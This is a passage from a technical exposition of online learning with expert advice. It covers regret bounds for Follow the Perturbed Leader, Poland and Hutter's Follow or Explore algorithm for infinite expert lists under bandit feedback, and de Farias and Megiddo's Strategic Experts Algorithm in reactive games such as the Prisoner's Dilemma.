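L_IFPL(T) ≤ Lᵢ(T) + (kᵢ − qᵢ)/η + maxⱼ(qⱼ − kⱼ)/η.

The average of qᵢ is 1. The average of the maximum is at most 1, because the probability that qⱼ − kⱼ reaches a positive number a is wⱼe⁻ᵃ, where wⱼ is the prior weight of expert j. The weights add up to at most 1, so the probability that any expert reaches a is at most e⁻ᵃ. The two averages cancel at worst, which leaves

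E[L_IFPL(T)] ≤ Lᵢ(T) + kᵢ/η.

Unlike IFPL, FPL doesn't know the current round's losses, but with enough noise this hardly changes its choice. If the noise of all experts except j is fixed, FPL follows j exactly when j's noise qⱼ reaches some threshold a. Adding one round's losses can shift j's score relative to any other expert's by at most ηB, so IFPL also follows j if qⱼ reaches a + ηB.

Now the exponential distribution is useful. Moving the threshold up by ηB shrinks the probability of reaching it by a factor of at most e^(ηB), wherever the threshold was. Hence, for every expert j,

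P(FPL follows j) ≤ e^(ηB) · P(IFPL follows j).

Multiplying both sides by j's loss and summing over all experts gives a bound with the same factor for the expected losses in the round. Since e^(−ηB) ≥ 1 − ηB, FPL's expected loss exceeds IFPL's by at most ηB times FPL's expected loss, and so by at most ηB².

**The learning rate.** Over T rounds the two comparisons add up to

expected regret against expert i ≤ kᵢ/η + ηB²T.

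A small η adds a lot of noise, which makes FPL behave almost like IFPL but increases the loss from the noise itself. A large η reduces that loss but makes the learner predictable again. The two terms are equal when η = √(kᵢ/T)/B, which gives a bound of 2B√(kᵢT). For n equally weighted experts, every kᵢ is ln n, so the expected regret is at most 2B√(T ln n).

For 16 experts, losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 333, or 0.033 per round.

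This choice of η requires the learner to know T in advance. Hutter and Poland show that a learner can instead lower η as it goes along. With n equal experts and losses of at most 1, they use ηₜ = √(ln n / 2t) and obtain a regret of at most 2√(2T ln n), which is worse by a factor of √2. They can also tie η to the learner's expected loss so far instead of the number of rounds, and the bound then depends on L, the total loss of the best expert:

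expected regret ≤ 2√(2(L + 1) ln n) + 8 ln n.

If the best of 16 experts loses only 100 points in 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 70, compared with 471 for the rate that depends only on the number of rounds played. The bound is therefore much smaller for an easy problem than in the worst case.

Unequal weights are harder to handle because the best η depends on the complexity of an expert not yet identified. With ηₜ = 1/√t, Hutter and Poland prove a regret of at most (kᵢ + 2)√T against expert i, whose complexity is kᵢ. Because the complexity is now outside the square root, the bound is much weaker for long programs. For an expert with the weight of a 1,000-bit program, kᵢ is about 693, and the bound per round drops below 0.1 only after about 48 million rounds.

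A hierarchy of FPL copies reduces this regret. One copy handles the experts with complexity up to 1, another handles those between 1 and 2, and so on, and a further FPL treats the copies as its experts. The regret then grows roughly like √(kᵢT), and the same program needs about 810,000 rounds. Both figures assume full feedback, which a learner in a reactive problem doesn't have.

Hedge, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, has guarantees similar to FPL's. It picks each expert with a probability that falls exponentially with the expert's past loss, and its bound is better than FPL's by a factor of √2 when the learning rate is fixed. Hutter and Poland still use FPL because its proof remains easy when the learning rate changes.

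### Fresh noise against an adaptive adversary

The proof assumed that the noise is drawn once for the whole game, but an adversary that watches the learner can gradually work out what was drawn. Suppose two experts, A and B, have equal weights. Each time the learner follows A, the adversary learns that the difference between their random numbers lies on one side of a threshold it can calculate, and each time the learner follows B, that it lies on the other side. By choosing the losses well, the adversary can keep narrowing the range in which the difference lies. Soon it can predict the learner's moves almost as well as if the learner were deterministic.

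If the learner draws new noise in every round, an adversary can learn nothing about the learner's next move from earlier ones. The expected loss per round against an oblivious adversary stays the same, because a new draw has the same distribution as the old one. The bound carries over unchanged.

This protection also carries over to adaptive adversaries. Poland's intuition is that FPL's current decision does not depend on its past decisions. With full feedback, the scores depend only on the experts' past losses and the new noise, so knowing which experts the learner followed does not help an adversary choose the next losses.

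Hutter and Poland make this precise by working backwards from the last round. The adversary's gain is the learner's expected loss minus the bound that the theorem allows for the losses chosen. By the last round, the losses from the learner's earlier moves are fixed, and those moves don't affect the probabilities of its next move. The adversary's best choice of final losses is therefore the same whatever those moves were. Given that, the same holds in the round before, and so on back to round 1. The adversary therefore never gains by waiting to see a move, and can do just as well by writing the whole list of losses in advance. The bound already holds against such a list, so it holds against this adversary too.

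Fresh noise also makes the result more reliable. With a single draw, one unlucky set of numbers can raise the learner's loss throughout the game, and the simplest general argument shows only that the loss reaches twice its expectation with probability at most one half. With independent draws, good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the learner faces a fixed list of losses and its expected total is 5,000, the chance that the actual total differs from that by 274 or more is under 1.4%, by Hutter and Poland's inequality.

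In Matching Pennies over 10,000 rounds, FPL with the two constant experts has an expected regret of at most 167. At least one of these experts loses no more than 5,000 rounds, so FPL's expected loss is at most 5,167, even against an opponent who has read its code, whereas the deterministic learner lost all 10,000 rounds. Against an opponent who guesses heads every time, FPL's expected loss is at most 167, while choosing by fair coin flips would lose 5,000 rounds on average.

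The protection depends on keeping the random draws secret until the learner has moved. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program, so an opponent who knows its starting value can run it too and win every round. Even if the draws are truly random, an opponent who knows the learner's code can calculate its probabilities and choose moves accordingly. The opponent can't push the expected regret above the bound, but a player may care about more than regret.

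The backward argument also needs full feedback, which Follow or Explore doesn't get. With bandit feedback, the learner's earlier moves determine which losses it has seen, so its present scores depend on its earlier noise, and an adversary may profit from knowing those moves.

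## Follow or Explore, the defensive universal learner

FPL needs a running total of each expert's losses, which a learner with bandit feedback can't keep. Follow or Explore (FoE) estimates these totals from the small share of rounds in which it tries an expert at random, and runs FPL on the estimates in all other rounds.

For a finite list of equally weighted experts, Follow or Explore (FoE) is an algorithm that Brendan McMahan and Avrim Blum published in 2004, except that FoE's parameters change over time. Poland and Hutter extended it to infinite lists, which to their knowledge was new for the nonstochastic bandit problem.

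### One round

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that an expert keeps control for only one round at a time. Each expert i has an entering time τᵢ and is active from that round on. Round t then goes like this:

1. Toss a biased coin that shows "explore" with probability γₜ, the exploration rate, and "follow" otherwise.
2. On "follow", run FPL on the active experts. Each gets the score ηₜL̂ᵢ(t−1) + kᵢ − qᵢ, where L̂ᵢ(t−1) is its estimated total loss so far and qᵢ is fresh exponential noise. Take the advice of the expert with the lowest score, and record an estimated loss of 0 for every active expert.
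3. On "explore", pick an active expert at random in proportion to the prior weights and take its advice. If this expert had probability uᵢ of being the pick and its loss is ℓ, record an estimated loss of ℓ/(uᵢγₜ) for it and 0 for the other active experts.
4. In either case, record the largest loss that an estimate could have reached in this round, B̂ₜ, for every expert that has not yet entered.

Poland and Hutter set γₜ = t^(−1/4), ηₜ = t^(−3/4) and τᵢ = wᵢ^(−8), rounded up. The learner therefore explores with probability 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.01 in round 100 million.

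*Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005), an earlier version of the same work, explains why the learner has to explore. Without exploration, it might wrongly dismiss a good expert, never follow it again and so never discover the mistake. The noise in the "follow" rounds has the same purpose as before.

### Why dividing by the probability works

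The chance that FoE explores in round t and picks expert i is γₜuᵢ. It then records ℓ/(γₜuᵢ), and otherwise it records 0. The average is

γₜuᵢ · ℓ/(γₜuᵢ) + (1 − γₜuᵢ) · 0 = ℓ,

which is the expert's true loss. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any single estimate is usually far off, because it is either zero or much too large, but over many rounds the errors tend to cancel. An adaptive adversary can't spoil this. It may choose ℓ in the light of everything that has happened so far, but it has to choose before the learner tosses the coin.

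But the estimates can be very large. If FoE tests an expert once in 20 rounds on average, it multiplies each loss it finds by 20. Exploring less often uses fewer rounds but makes the estimates larger and more erratic, and most of the proof deals with limiting this effect.

FoE also ignores its losses in "follow" rounds, which make up most of the rounds. To use them, it would have to divide each loss by the probability that FPL chose that round's expert. FPL never calculates this probability because it only draws noise and compares scores.

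### Experts that enter late

In an infinite list, some experts have tiny weights. If FoE explored an expert with a weight of one in a billion, it would have to multiply the loss by at least a billion. The entering times prevent this. With τᵢ = wᵢ^(−8), every active expert in round t has a weight of at least t^(−1/8), so no estimate can exceed t^(1/4) · t^(1/8) = t^(3/8), which is about 32 in round 10,000 and 1,000 in round 100 million.

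Since the weights add up to at most 1, at most t^(1/8) experts can be active in round t, which means at most three in round 10,000 and ten in round 100 million. The learner therefore consults only finitely many experts in each round, and it is computable if the experts are.

Taken literally, the rule leaves the learner with no active experts at first. If the heaviest expert has weight 1/3, none is active before round 3⁸ = 6,561. The learner can play anything until then, because a fixed number of rounds has no effect on the long-run average.

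### Three rounds of Matching Pennies

Suppose the experts "always heads" and "always tails" each have weight 1/3, and a third expert, which alternates between heads and tails, has weight 1/10. Experts further down the list have the remaining weight. The constant experts enter in round 6,561, and the alternating one enters in round 100 million.

In round 10,000, γ is 0.1 and η is 0.001. The two active experts have equal weights, so exploration picks each with probability 1/2, and a loss of 1 counts as 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. The estimated loss for inactive experts is B̂ = 1/(0.1 × 1/3) = 30. Suppose that since entering, "always heads" has a total estimated loss of 2,000 and "always tails" has 1,500.

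In round 10,000, the coin shows "follow". The noise is 1.4 for heads and 0.3 for tails, and both experts have complexity ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Heads scores 2.0 + 1.1 − 1.4 = 1.7 and tails scores 1.5 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 2.3, so the learner shows heads, which has the lower score, although tails has the better record. The noise causes this with probability ½e^(−0.5), or about 30%. The opponent has guessed heads, so the learner loses 1. It records 0 for both experts.

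In round 10,001, the coin shows "explore" and the learner randomly picks "always tails". The opponent has guessed tails, so the learner loses 1 again. This time the loss counts, and the estimated total of "always tails" rises by 20 to 1,520.

In round 10,002, the coin shows "follow". The gap between the experts has shrunk from 500 to 480, and the probability of following heads has risen from 30.3% to 30.9%. The noise is 0.8 for heads and 1.1 for tails, which gives scores of 2.3 and 1.5. The learner shows tails and the opponent has guessed heads, so the learner incurs no loss.

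In each of these rounds the alternating expert receives another 30 points, although no expert can actually lose more than 1. When it enters in round 100 million, its estimated total is about 24 billion. FoE then tests it from time to time, but FPL will almost never follow it until the other experts' totals have caught up, which takes at least about 24 billion more rounds. The proof uses this heavy penalty, although it looks perverse.

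### The proof, link by link

Poland and Hutter compare FoE with expert i through a chain of intermediate quantities:

The analysis compares the actual loss of Follow or Explore (FoE) with that of expert i in several steps. It first relates FoE's actual loss to its expected loss, and then to the expected loss of Follow the Perturbed Leader (FPL). Next, it relates FPL's expected loss to its estimated loss, and then to the estimated loss of Infeasible FPL (IFPL). Finally, it relates IFPL's estimated loss to expert i's estimated loss, and then to expert i's actual loss.

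IFPL is again the imaginary learner that is given the current round's losses before it moves, except that here it is given the estimated losses. Each link bounds how much the quantity on the left can exceed the one on the right, and these bounds add up to a bound on the regret.

The first link bounds the difference between FoE's actual and expected loss, which is due to chance. In each round, the loss differs from its expectation by at most 1, and the difference has mean zero given the past, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. By Azuma's inequality, the total after T rounds is at most √(2T ln(4/δ)) in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Poland and Hutter choose δ = T^(−2), so this bound grows like √(T ln T).

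FoE differs from FPL only when it explores. In the worst case it loses a full point each time it explores, for a total of Σ t^(−1/4), or about (4/3)T^(3/4).

FPL's expected loss is the same whether it is computed from the true losses or the estimated ones, because the estimates are unbiased and FPL's choice in a round is independent of the exploration in that round. FPL can have a nonzero estimated loss only in rounds when FoE explores, even though FPL does not decide the move in those rounds.

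The link from FPL to IFPL uses the argument from the full-feedback proof. In "follow" rounds, all active experts have an estimated loss of 0, so knowing the estimates in advance makes no difference. In an exploration round, the advantage is at most ηₜB̂ₜ². Since exploration happens with probability γₜ, the average cost is at most

γₜηₜB̂ₜ² ≤ t^(−1/4) · t^(−3/4) · t^(3/4) = t^(−1/4),

which again adds up to about (4/3)T^(3/4).

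IFPL's estimated loss exceeds that of expert i by at most (kᵢ + 1)/η_T = (kᵢ + 1)T^(3/4). The proof relies on the penalty for inactive experts. The full-feedback proof used induction, which required the learner's total loss so far to be no higher than that of the expert it followed next. If a new expert started with a total of zero, the induction would fail as soon as the learner followed it. The penalty gives a new expert the highest possible estimate for every earlier round, so the learner's total can't be higher and the induction holds.

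It remains to get from expert i's estimated loss back to its actual loss. Before it entered, the expert received up to B̂ₜ points in each of fewer than wᵢ^(−8) rounds. Just before it enters, 1/γₜ is at most wᵢ^(−2) and every active weight is at least wᵢ, so B̂ₜ is at most wᵢ^(−3). The total is at most wᵢ^(−11). After the expert has entered, the difference between its estimated and actual totals is another martingale, but with steps as large as B̂ₜ. Azuma's inequality gives

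√(2 ln(4/δ) · Σ B̂ₜ²), where Σ B̂ₜ² ≤ Σ t^(3/4) ≈ (4/7)T^(7/4).

The square root of T^(7/4) is T^(7/8), so this term grows like T^(7/8)√ln T.

With T = 100 million and an expert of weight 1/3, the amounts are as follows.

| Source of regret | Growth | Limit after 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in FoE's own losses | √(T ln T) | 87,000 |
| Exploration | T^(3/4) | 1.3 million |
| FPL not knowing the current estimates | T^(3/4) | 1.3 million |
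| Noise and complexity | (k + 1)T^(3/4) | 2.1 million |
| Estimates before the expert enters | w^(−11) | 0.2 million |
| Errors in the estimates afterwards | T^(7/8)√ln T | 66 million |

Poland and Hutter write the sum as

regret against expert i = O(wᵢ^(−11) + kᵢT^(7/8)√ln T),

which holds both in expectation and with probability at least 1 − T^(−2). The O hides constant factors. The complexity kᵢ really belongs to a T^(3/4) term, so this is a slightly generous way of writing it.

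The published theorem that combines the links mistakenly has the sum of the B̂ₜ under the square root, instead of the sum of their squares as in the lemma for the estimation errors. An earlier version, from January 2005, includes the square. Without it, this term would grow only like T^(11/16)√ln T, and no term in the sum would require the stated regret of order T^(7/8).

The probabilities of failure, T^(−2), have a finite sum over all T, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the bound fails for only finitely many T, with probability one. Because the regret per round goes to zero, FoE is asymptotically optimal with respect to every expert on the list.

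The regret rate is worse when the list of experts is infinite. With n equally weighted experts, the earlier version has regret of order n²T^(3/4)√ln T. In that case the largest estimate is n·t^(1/4), which grows only because the learner explores less often over time. With an infinite list, the largest estimate also grows because experts with lower weights keep entering, and this raises the power of T from 3/4 to 7/8.

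The proof also extends to losses that grow over time. If the upper limit on losses is t^(1/16) instead of 1, entering times of w^(−16) leave the T^(7/8)√ln T term unchanged, and w^(−11) becomes w^(−22). Poland and Hutter need this extension for reactive problems, where an expert keeps control for increasingly long blocks.

### Two arguments for an adaptive adversary

Because FoE's explorations determine which losses go into its record, the full-feedback argument against an adaptive adversary does not apply to it directly.

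McMahan and Blum's solution, which Poland and Hutter adopted, is to analyse FPL using the estimated losses. Once the results of all explorations are fixed, FPL has a complete list of estimates after every round, as it would with full feedback, so the earlier argument applies. But the resulting bound concerns estimated losses, so the proof uses a martingale argument to show that the estimated total of expert i is close to its actual total in the game that took place. This works against an adaptive adversary because the next error averages zero whatever loss the adversary chooses. The argument also allows for an unusually bad run of errors, and that allowance is by far the largest item in the table.

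Poland found a way to avoid it in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*. His argument looks at the game after it has finished:

1. Let FoE play T rounds against the adaptive adversary, with fresh noise in every round, and keep a list of all losses and estimates.
2. Now imagine a second FPL that draws its noise once and uses it in every round of this list.
3. In each round, the two versions see the same estimates, and their noise has the same distribution. They therefore choose each expert with the same probability and have the same expected loss.
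4. The imaginary version never makes a move, so the adversary never reacts to it. From its point of view, the list might as well have existed before the game.
5. The proof for an oblivious adversary therefore applies to the imaginary version, and its bound carries over to the real one.

The comparison with expert i is now between expected losses, and there the errors in the estimates cancel exactly. The largest term disappears, and with the same settings as before the expected regret is

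O(wᵢ^(−11) + kᵢT^(3/4)).

Poland calls the argument subtle at first glance and encourages readers to check every step. He gives the full proof for finitely many experts. For infinite lists of experts, he outlines it and refers to the joint paper for several steps.

Poland and Hutter add that a similar bound holds with high probability, which is plausible even though the errors no longer cancel exactly. Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible error in each round. Freedman's inequality also uses how rarely large errors occur, and it bounds their total by roughly T^(11/16), which is less than T^(3/4). By coincidence, this is also the order of the term with the missing square.

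Poland states the argument not just for FoE but for any algorithm that chooses its expert by independent random sampling based on past cumulative scores. Such an algorithm has the same regret bound against an adaptive adversary as against an oblivious one, with full or partial feedback. This is still ordinary regret, which takes the adversary's actual choices as given.

### Choosing the settings

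The exponents 1/4, 3/4 and 8 are one choice among many. Let an expert enter at time w^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1/2, and let the exploration rate be t^(−β). The largest estimate in round t is t^(α+β). Exploration adds about T^(1−β) to the regret, and the noise adds about T^(2α+2β). The two are equal when β = (1 − 2α)/3, and the regret then grows like T^((2+2α)/3). The term for the time before an expert enters is w^(−(1 + 1/α + β/α)).

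| α | Entering time | Exploration rate | Growth with T | Term for the expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | w^(−5) | t^(−0.2) | T^0.8 | w^(−7) |
| 1/8 | w^(−8) | t^(−0.25) | T^0.75 | w^(−11) |
| 1/20 | w^(−20) | t^(−0.3) | T^0.7 | w^(−27) |

Letting experts in later improves the rate and increases the fixed term. A small enough α gives T^(2/3+ε) for any positive ε, but the power of 1/w grows without limit as α shrinks. A known lower bound of order T^(2/3) for learners that use so few of their observations rules out a better rate.

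### Using every observation

A learner could do better by also using the losses from its "follow" rounds, as Poland shows for a finite number of experts. If the probability of choosing each expert is known, FPL can divide every observed loss by that probability. Its regret over T rounds with n experts is then at most 2√(2Tn ln n), compared with 4(Tn√ln n)^(2/3) when it learns only from exploration. For 16 experts and a million rounds, these bounds are about 19,000 and 357,000.

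This version needs no exploration. An expert's estimated loss can grow only while the learner follows it, so a neglected expert sooner or later has the best record again. If the learner counted rewards instead, only the followed expert could improve its record, and the learner might stay with it forever.

The probabilities are difficult to obtain, so Poland estimates them by redrawing the noise many times and counting how often the same expert wins. In round t this takes about 2t² ln(2√t) repetitions, or more than 8 million in round 1,000. The estimation adds only 7√T to the regret bound.

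### Later algorithms for infinite lists

The journal version of this work, *Nonstochastic bandits* (Poland, 2008), appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science*. It covers countable decision sets, unbounded costs and reactive environments, which correspond to FoE's infinite list of experts, growing losses and opponents that respond to the learner.

A newer algorithm, EXPINF, resembles FoE in its results. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, take it from earlier work and state its guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret over T rounds against each of the first T^(1/8) experts on the list is at most

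c · T^(3/4) √ln T · ln(T/δ),

where c is a fixed constant. Expert number i is thus covered from round i⁸ on, much as FoE admits an expert of weight w in round w^(−8). EXPINF has no separate term for the expert's weight, because the guarantee simply doesn't mention experts further down the list. As a component it uses EXP3.IX, a bandit algorithm for a finite number of options.

Blanchard and colleagues use EXPINF for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information (the context) before each decision, such as what an online shop knows about a customer. They want a learner that does as well in the long run as any fixed rule for turning contexts into actions. This is stronger than FoE's guarantee, which covers only rules that a program can compute, and those rules can be listed.

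Blanchard and colleagues prove that the stronger goal sometimes cannot be achieved. For finitely many actions and a rich enough set of contexts, such as the real numbers, no single algorithm succeeds on every stream of contexts on which some algorithm could succeed. A learner can learn separately for each context, which works if the same contexts keep coming back, or look for a rule that works well across all contexts, which is better if most of them are new. When rewards do not change over time, it can test both approaches and use the better one. But an adversary can make the rewards behave one way during the test and another way afterwards.

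*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) proves that universal learning is impossible when there are uncountably many actions, too many to put on an infinite list, even if the rewards never change. Suppose that only one number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random, earns a reward. A learner that tries one number per round forever will, with probability one, never find it. A universal expert class avoids this problem because all programs fit on an infinite list.

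Unlike FoE, some algorithms use the fact that many experts recommend the same action. If there are only K actions, the reward of one action gives information about every expert that recommended it. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh, 2021) describes two algorithms that use this information, both for an oblivious adversary. Exp4, an older method, can achieve an expected regret of order √(KT ln i*), where i* is the position of the best expert on the list. For programs in order of length, ln i* is roughly proportional to the length of the best program, so even a long program would add little to the regret. But running Exp4 would require consulting infinitely many experts in every round.

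Their own algorithm, Best Expert Search (BEES), consults finitely many. It works in epochs and doubles both the length of the epoch and the number of experts each time. With high probability, its regret is of order

i*K + √(KT),

apart from logarithmic factors. When i* is no larger than about √(T/K), this is close to the best possible. With two actions, the first term is 2,000 for the thousandth expert. FoE's term w^(−11) would be around 10⁶⁸ if the weights were 0.607/i². For programs, BEES still has a cost that grows exponentially with length, because an L-bit program is at position 2ᴸ or so.

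Meng and colleagues also found in simulations that a learner that uses a fixed selection of experts from the start can do worse than BEES.

It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in a reactive problem, where the learner has to follow an expert for a whole block of rounds to find out how the opponent responds. With two actions, a block of B rounds allows 2ᴮ sequences of moves, so two experts will rarely agree on a long block, and following one gives little information about how the other would do.

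## Learning against opponents that react to the learner's moves

FoE learns to defect against tit-for-tat if its experts keep control for only one round at a time. Whichever move tit-for-tat makes in a round, "always defect" earns one point more than "always cooperate", so any learner with low regret ends up defecting. A learner that cooperates for 100 rounds earns 300 points but has a regret of 100, because "always defect" would have earned 400 against the same 100 cooperative moves.

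The comparison changes if each expert keeps control for two rounds, because the second round then includes tit-for-tat's response to the first.

| Tit-for-tat's first move in the block | Learner cooperates twice | Learner defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Defect | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Over a block of two rounds, if tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, a learner that always cooperates averages 3 points a round and one that always defects averages 2.5. If tit-for-tat starts by defecting, the averages are 1.5 and 1. Over a block of B rounds, always cooperating earns 2B − 3 points more than always defecting, whichever move tit-for-tat starts with. Defecting therefore earns 1 point more in a single round, but cooperating earns 1 point more over two rounds and 17 more over ten.

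Two-round trials are enough against tit-for-tat, but Poland and Hutter also consider opponents that cooperate only after the learner has cooperated two or three times in a row. Suppose the opponent requires k cooperative moves and the learner has just defected. Cooperating for the next B rounds earns 3(B − k) points and defecting earns B, so cooperation scores higher only if B is greater than 1.5k. The trial must therefore last at least four rounds for k = 2 and five for k = 3. No fixed length works for every k, so a learner that doesn't know its opponent has to keep lengthening its trials.

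### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

In 2003 de Farias and Megiddo presented an algorithm that follows an expert for longer each time it picks that expert. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm (SEA) has a finite list of experts. For each one it keeps the number of blocks in which it has followed the expert, N, and the average reward per round in those blocks, M. Both start at zero. Block i then goes like this:

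1. With probability 1/i, explore by picking an expert uniformly at random. Otherwise, pick the expert with the highest M, breaking ties at random.
2. Add 1 to this expert's N and follow its advice for N rounds.
3. Calculate the average reward R in these rounds and replace M with M + 2(R − M)/(N + 1).

The factor 2/(N + 1) weights every round equally in the average. After N blocks, SEA has followed the expert for 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 rounds, N of them in the latest block. SEA does not use what the expert might have earned in any other round.

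Suppose SEA plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat with the experts "always defect" and "always cooperate", and starts with "always defect". It earns 4 in the opening block, which lasts one round, and 1 a round in the next few blocks, so the average for "always defect" falls from 4 to 2, then 1.5, and on towards 1. SEA first tries "always cooperate" for a single round, just after a defection, and earns 0. The second trial lasts two rounds and earns 0 and 3, for an overall average of 1. The third earns 0, 3 and 3, which raises the average to 1.5. "Always cooperate" now has the higher average, which climbs towards 3 as SEA continues to follow it.

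Getting that far may take a long time. After the opening block, SEA explores with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, and half of the explorations go to "always defect". The expected number of trials of "always cooperate" reaches three only around block 616, after about 190,000 rounds of mostly defecting. If SEA had started with "always cooperate", it would have earned 3 from the start and rarely switched away.

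### Two theorems

De Farias and Megiddo's first theorem holds against any opponent. With probability one, SEA's long-run average reward is at least as high as the average that any expert earned in the rounds when SEA followed it. These averages may never settle, so the theorem compares the lowest levels to which they keep returning. The proof shows that SEA follows a clearly inferior expert in a share of the blocks that shrinks to zero. An expert with a long record needs many more blocks before its average falls noticeably, and while its average is below the best one, SEA follows it only when exploring.

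This is a weak guarantee against a hostile opponent. In Matching Pennies with the experts "always heads" and "always tails", an opponent can watch the first round of each block and then guess the same face until the block ends. As the blocks get longer, SEA loses almost every round. The theorem still holds because each expert also loses almost every round while SEA follows it. De Farias and Megiddo point out that if one of the experts secures the minimax value of a game (the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does), SEA does too. In Matching Pennies, an expert that tosses a fair coin every round would be enough. The expert could also be a regret-minimising algorithm, such as FPL with fresh noise.

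The second theorem compares SEA with what each expert would have earned if it had played alone from the start. No algorithm can match this against every opponent, because an opponent might reward only players who open with a secret sequence of moves. De Farias and Megiddo therefore require the opponent to be flexible. An opponent is flexible with respect to an expert if there are constants μ, c and a, with a greater than 1/4, such that

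E |average reward over the next s rounds − μ| ≤ c/sᵃ

when the learner follows the expert for those s rounds. The inequality must hold for every s and after every possible history. So whatever the learner has done before, a long enough trial of the expert gives a good estimate of μ, and the length it needs does not depend on the history.

Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to both constant experts. Over s rounds, "always cooperate" averages 3 if tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and 3 − 3/s if it starts by defecting. In the same two cases, "always defect" averages 1 + 3/s and 1. The definition therefore holds with c = 3 and a = 1, where μ is 3 for "always cooperate" and 1 for "always defect".

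If the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert, SEA's long-run average reward is at least the highest μ, with probability one. Against tit-for-tat, this means at least 3 points a round. The proof shows that each expert's average M converges to its μ, then applies the first theorem. The convergence step appears to be why a must exceed 1/4, since it needs the fourth powers of the errors to have a finite sum.

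de Farias and Megiddo give finite automata as a broader example. Such an opponent has a finite number of internal states, and each state has its own probabilities for the next move. After each round it passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the state and on what happened in the round. If the expert is also a finite automaton, the pair of states, one for each player, forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. The opponent is flexible with respect to the expert if the chain has a single recurrent class, a set of states that the chain cannot leave and keeps revisiting. Wherever the learner's earlier moves have left the opponent, the pair then ends up in the same set and earns the same long-run average.

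Tit-for-tat has two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect". Against "always cooperate", it moves to the first state after at most one round and stays there. An opponent that answers a single defection by defecting forever also has two states, but "always cooperate" can't get it out of "about to defect". The chain therefore has two recurrent classes, so this opponent isn't flexible. The number of states can be arbitrarily large, although more states may slow convergence.

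Opponents with long memories may be flexible too, if they gradually forget. De Farias and Megiddo mention a player who looks at how often each move has occurred but gives recent rounds more weight.

### How much to explore

*Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2006) makes SEA one member of a family of algorithms with different exploration probabilities and block lengths. The conference version also replaces flexibility with a weaker notion, the value of an expert. An expert's value is the largest μ for which, after any history, its expected average reward over the next s rounds is at least μ − c/sᵃ, for a given positive exponent a and some constant c. An expert may earn more than its value after some histories, so its average reward need not converge.

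Under this definition, each expert has a value even against an opponent that defects forever once the learner has defected. "Always cooperate" has a value of 0, because it earns nothing after the opponent starts defecting, and "always defect" has a value of 1. The learner is therefore guaranteed only 1 point a round against this opponent, although it would have earned 3 by cooperating from the start.

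If each expert's block length grows by one round every time the learner follows it, two conditions on the exploration probabilities ensure that the learner's long-run average reward is at least the highest value of any expert. The expected number of explorations must grow without limit, so that the learner keeps testing every expert, and their share of the blocks must shrink to zero. SEA's probability of 1/i in block i satisfies both conditions but is a poor choice, as the example above suggests, because the expected number of explorations grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks. The bounds on the number of blocks SEA needs therefore grow exponentially with the number of experts and with 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in average reward.

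| Probability of exploring in block i | Expected explorations in a million blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 14 | Reaches the best value, but may need exponentially many blocks |
| i^(−1/2) | 2,000 | Reaches the best value, with a polynomial number of blocks for a given ε |
| i^(−1/4), the rate FoE uses | 42,000 | The same, with a higher power of 1/ε |
| 5% throughout | 50,000 | Keeps noticing changes in the opponent, but may stay short of the best value |
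| 1 at first, then 0 | Fixed in advance | Gives the smallest bound for a fixed number of blocks, but misses later changes |

With an exploration rate of i^(−1/2), the required number of blocks grows like 1/ε⁵, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 32 times as many blocks. A constant exploration rate gives the same exponent if the rate is proportional to ε². Exploring only at the beginning is hard to set up, because the right time to stop exploring depends on properties of the opponent that the learner may not be able to observe.

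Farias and Megiddo also consider blocks of a fixed length L, since growing blocks may take too long in practice. This lowers the guarantee by c/Lᵃ. Against tit-for-tat, where c = 3 and a = 1, blocks of 30 rounds guarantee a long-run average of about 2.9 instead of 3. For an opponent that takes longer to respond, c may be so large that the same blocks guarantee nothing useful.

### Growing blocks in FoE

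Poland and Hutter give FoE the same ability with a small change. FoE picks an expert as before, but now follows that expert for a whole block of rounds and treats the sum of the expert's losses over the block as one large loss. Block t lasts ⌊t^(1/16)⌋ rounds, whichever expert is chosen.

These blocks grow so slowly that the first of length 2 is block 65,536 (2¹⁶). For a finite list of equally weighted experts, Poland and Hutter prove their theorem with the faster schedule t^(1/8), and in their simulations they use t^0.24. They state that similar bounds hold for any growth slower than t^(1/4).

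| Block length | First reached with t^(1/16) | With t^(1/8) | With t^0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Block 65,536 | Block 256 | Block 18 |
| 3 | Block 43 million | Block 6,561 | Block 98 |
| 4 | Block 4.3 billion | Block 65,536 | Block 323 |

Their simulated matches with FoE last 20,000 rounds. Under the schedule for infinite lists, a match of that length would end before the first two-round block, so FoE would have no reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

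Longer blocks also mean larger losses, so experts enter later, in block w^(−16) for an expert of weight w. This keeps the largest possible estimate (the block length divided by the exploration probability and the smallest active weight) at

t^(1/16) · t^(1/4) · t^(1/16) = t^(3/8),

exactly as it was with one-round blocks, and the regret after T blocks is again of order T^(7/8)√ln T, plus a fixed term of order w^(−22).

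An expert of weight w thus enters when blocks reach 1/w rounds. If "always cooperate" and "always defect" each have weight 1/2, both enter in block 65,536, when blocks reach two rounds, so neither ever plays a one-round block. If "always cooperate" is instead a 10-bit program, it does not enter until block 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, when blocks are 1,024 rounds long.

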